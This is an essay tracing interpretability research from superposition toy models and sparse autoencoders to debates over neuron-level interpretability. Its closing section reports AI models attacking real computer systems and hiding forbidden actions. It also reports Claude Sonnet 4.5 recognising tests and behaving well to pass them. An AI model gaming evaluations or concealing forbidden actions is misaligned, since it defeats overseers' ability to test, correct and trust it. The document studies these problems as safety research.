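In 2020 superposition was a guess based on the car circuit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) tested whether a network could store more features than it had dimensions. Olah was a core contributor and the paper's corresponding author.

They trained a very small network to compress a list of numbers and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

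Here x is the input, a list of n feature values. W is a grid of weights that turns x into a shorter list h of m numbers. The network then applies the same weights in reverse (Wᵀ), adds constants b, and replaces negative values with zero to produce the output x′. Each feature's column in W is the direction that represents it in the compressed space. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ close to x, and errors on important features count more.

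The result depends on sparsity, which is how often a feature is absent. In the experiment each feature was zero with probability S, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Features of real data are plausibly sparse; most photographs, for example, contain no car.

The simplest case has two features and one number to store them in. The network can give the features opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and the network rebuilds both values perfectly. But if x₂ is 0.6, h is only 0.2, and the network rebuilds the values as 0.2 and 0. The scheme fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability (1 − S)², where S is the sparsity. That probability is 100% at zero sparsity, 4% at 80% sparsity and 1% at 90%.

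Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions:

- At zero sparsity, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the least important.
- At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

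Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart. Suppose feature 1 has the value 1, the others are zero, and every direction has length one. Before the last step, the network's readings for the five features are the cosines of the angles between them and feature 1:

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

Replacing negative values with zero removes the two large errors and leaves two small ones, on the neighbours. The network can reduce those with a slightly negative b, and it lengthens the directions to compensate. These errors are called interference, and they get worse when several features are active together. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are active in only about 8% of inputs, so the benefit of storing three extra features outweighs the occasional interference. Without the step that removes negative values, storing more features than there are dimensions is never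 worthwhile.

"Toy Models of Superposition" clearly demonstrated that superposition can happen, using a network whose features Elhage and colleagues knew because they had invented them. But they had also built in conditions that favour superposition by making the features sparse and giving the network fewer dimensions than features. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

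The experiment didn't need a large model, so Olah could have done it at OpenAI or at a university (one affiliation on the paper is Harvard). The move probably affected who he worked with more than which questions he studied. His co-authors included Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI colleagues.

### Undoing superposition with sparse autoencoders

If a language model stores its features in this way, researchers have to work backwards from a few numbers to the many features behind them. They can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to do this. It takes a list a of the model's internal numbers and computes

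f = max(0, Ea + c)

â = Df + d

where f is a much longer list of feature values and â is an attempt to rebuild a from them. E and D are grids of weights, and c and d are constants. Training tries to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term penalises errors in rebuilding a. The other term penalises active features, and the researchers choose λ to set how strong that penalty is.

The pentagon shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose the two stored numbers give a point 0.62 of the way along feature 1's direction. Either feature 1 with a value of 0.62 or its two neighbours with values of 1 each would produce that point. The penalty is 0.62λ for feature 1 alone and 2λ for the neighbours, so it favours feature 1. That choice is more likely to be right when features are rare, though it will be wrong whenever the neighbours were active together.

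In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They split the layer's activity into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extended this to Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active for each token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. This feature was a direction spread over many of the model's internal numbers. The Clarity team at OpenAI had suspected something similar when it could not find a San Francisco neuron in CLIP.

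The following year the team returned to circuits, with features like these in place of neurons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas and on to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

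Sparse autoencoders also lose information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the original activity at one point in a language model with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit built from such features may therefore omit much of what the model does. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on the method. The team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had expected classifiers built on these features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but that this was mostly false.

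The move perhaps mattered most for the Claude 3 Sonnet research, because outsiders could not have examined that model's internal activity. This fits Olah's 2021 argument for doing safety research at a company that trains large models. However, research at this scale did not necessarily require a new company, since OpenAI published a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4 about two weeks after the Sonnet research. The basic method did not depend on Anthropic either. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of learned features in place of neurons to a 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues as well as to Bricken's.

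### What continued at OpenAI

Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on the Clarity team, started a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically. For each neuron in GPT-2, a much older language model, GPT-4 read passages that activated it and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched its actual activity. Cammarata wrote in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The figure partly reflects how well GPT-4 explained neurons, since a neuron with a clear role would fail the test if GPT-4 described it badly.

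Anthropic's researchers also found individual neurons hard to interpret that year. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, as Cammarata notes, the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability. So by 2023 both companies were studying language models and getting similar results, as one would roughly expect if the rise of language models had set their research agenda. OpenAI then automated the explanation of neurons, while Anthropic looked for better units to explain. Olah's presence may account for some of this difference, since he preferred human understanding to analysis by AI. The difference did not last long, because OpenAI had its own sparse autoencoder the next year.

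### Was superposition the wrong explanation?

By 2026 Cammarata had moved to Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and had changed his mind about the evidence he and Olah had found together. They discovered the car circuit in 2019 and thought it showed a network storing the car feature among dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. He also says that he never saw another such circuit and knows of none in published work.

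He also disputes the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, which responds to cats and cars. His new explanation, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based on coverage in MIT Technology Review, is that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, had considered a shared visual property in 2020 and rejected it.

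I think the networks Cammarata retrained are more persuasive. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When he retrained it with newer design improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated features in the same neuron when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have done this most. He found that their neurons covered broader categories instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is a real test of superposition as an account of that network, although it covers one family of image models and relies on his own judgement of what counts as a sensible category.

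His evidence for language models is more preliminary. A neuron in these models can output negative as well as positive numbers, so he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main role, about 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

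The percentages depend on the threshold for saying a neuron has a single job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and on how much of the neuron's weaker activity one examines. Researchers can also be too generous, because with enough ingenuity they can find a link between almost any two things a neuron responds to. The explanation therefore needs to predict something new.

Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that included Cammarata, took up that problem in November. Given only a written description of a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an AI judge could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is a fairly easy comparison. Text that an AI wrote using the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions capture at least part of what those neurons do. The team concedes that some neurons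 are polysemantic.

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, whose research Olah had cited in 2021 as a reason for optimism, wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's number and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, since someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

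A test on 23 open models bears on that difficulty. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token, and their model's loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. Across the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose about 20-fold:

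36 × (21.5 ÷ 37.9) ≈ 20

That is an increase from about 14,000 neurons to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of conventional models, though by only 1.4 times in one. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's model was less sparse than it had seemed, because Goodfire had not cut one part of the network, which is active for every token. With that part included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%.

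This is consistent with the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. A neuron can have a single clear job and still be one of 286,000 that matter for the next word. But these results do mean that a full explanation of one step gets much longer as models grow, the scaling problem that worried Olah in 2021.

Some support for Cammarata has come from Olah's own company. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), based on research that Jasmine Shone did on an Anthropic fellowship, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model contributes the word "John" both for the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron seems polysemantic if one looks only at what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap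 sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

Superposition could also be real but occur somewhere other than the neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. She thinks compression is needed much more there, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. This fits the 2022 experiment reasonably well, because the compressed list h was also a plain list of numbers rather than a layer of neurons. Sparse autoencoders would still have a use, since *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied them to the residual stream.

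If Cammarata is right, Anthropic spent years building tools to get around neurons that researchers could have studied directly. The move did not cause this mistake, since he and Olah made it together at OpenAI and Cammarata still held the same view after Olah left. Anthropic's heavy investment in interpretability may have made the mistake more expensive.

### The turn to present-day safety

On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus substantially over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying, at other levels of detail, how models think.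 Nanda and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, after concluding that nearly complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach.

Lindsey gives practical reasons. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so what they write may reveal less.

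The team had already done some work of this kind. Nanda and colleagues recount that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's team found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without needing a complete account of the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could also be useful without such an account. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

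These uses are closer to the modest outcomes Olah listed in 2021 than to the complete understanding he most wanted. His move explains little of the change, because Google DeepMind changed its approach first and the problems Lindsey lists come from more capable models, which several companies were building. Cammarata, who had stayed at OpenAI when Olah left in 2020, was now at a third company and arguing for the neuron-by-neuron approach he and Olah had started with.
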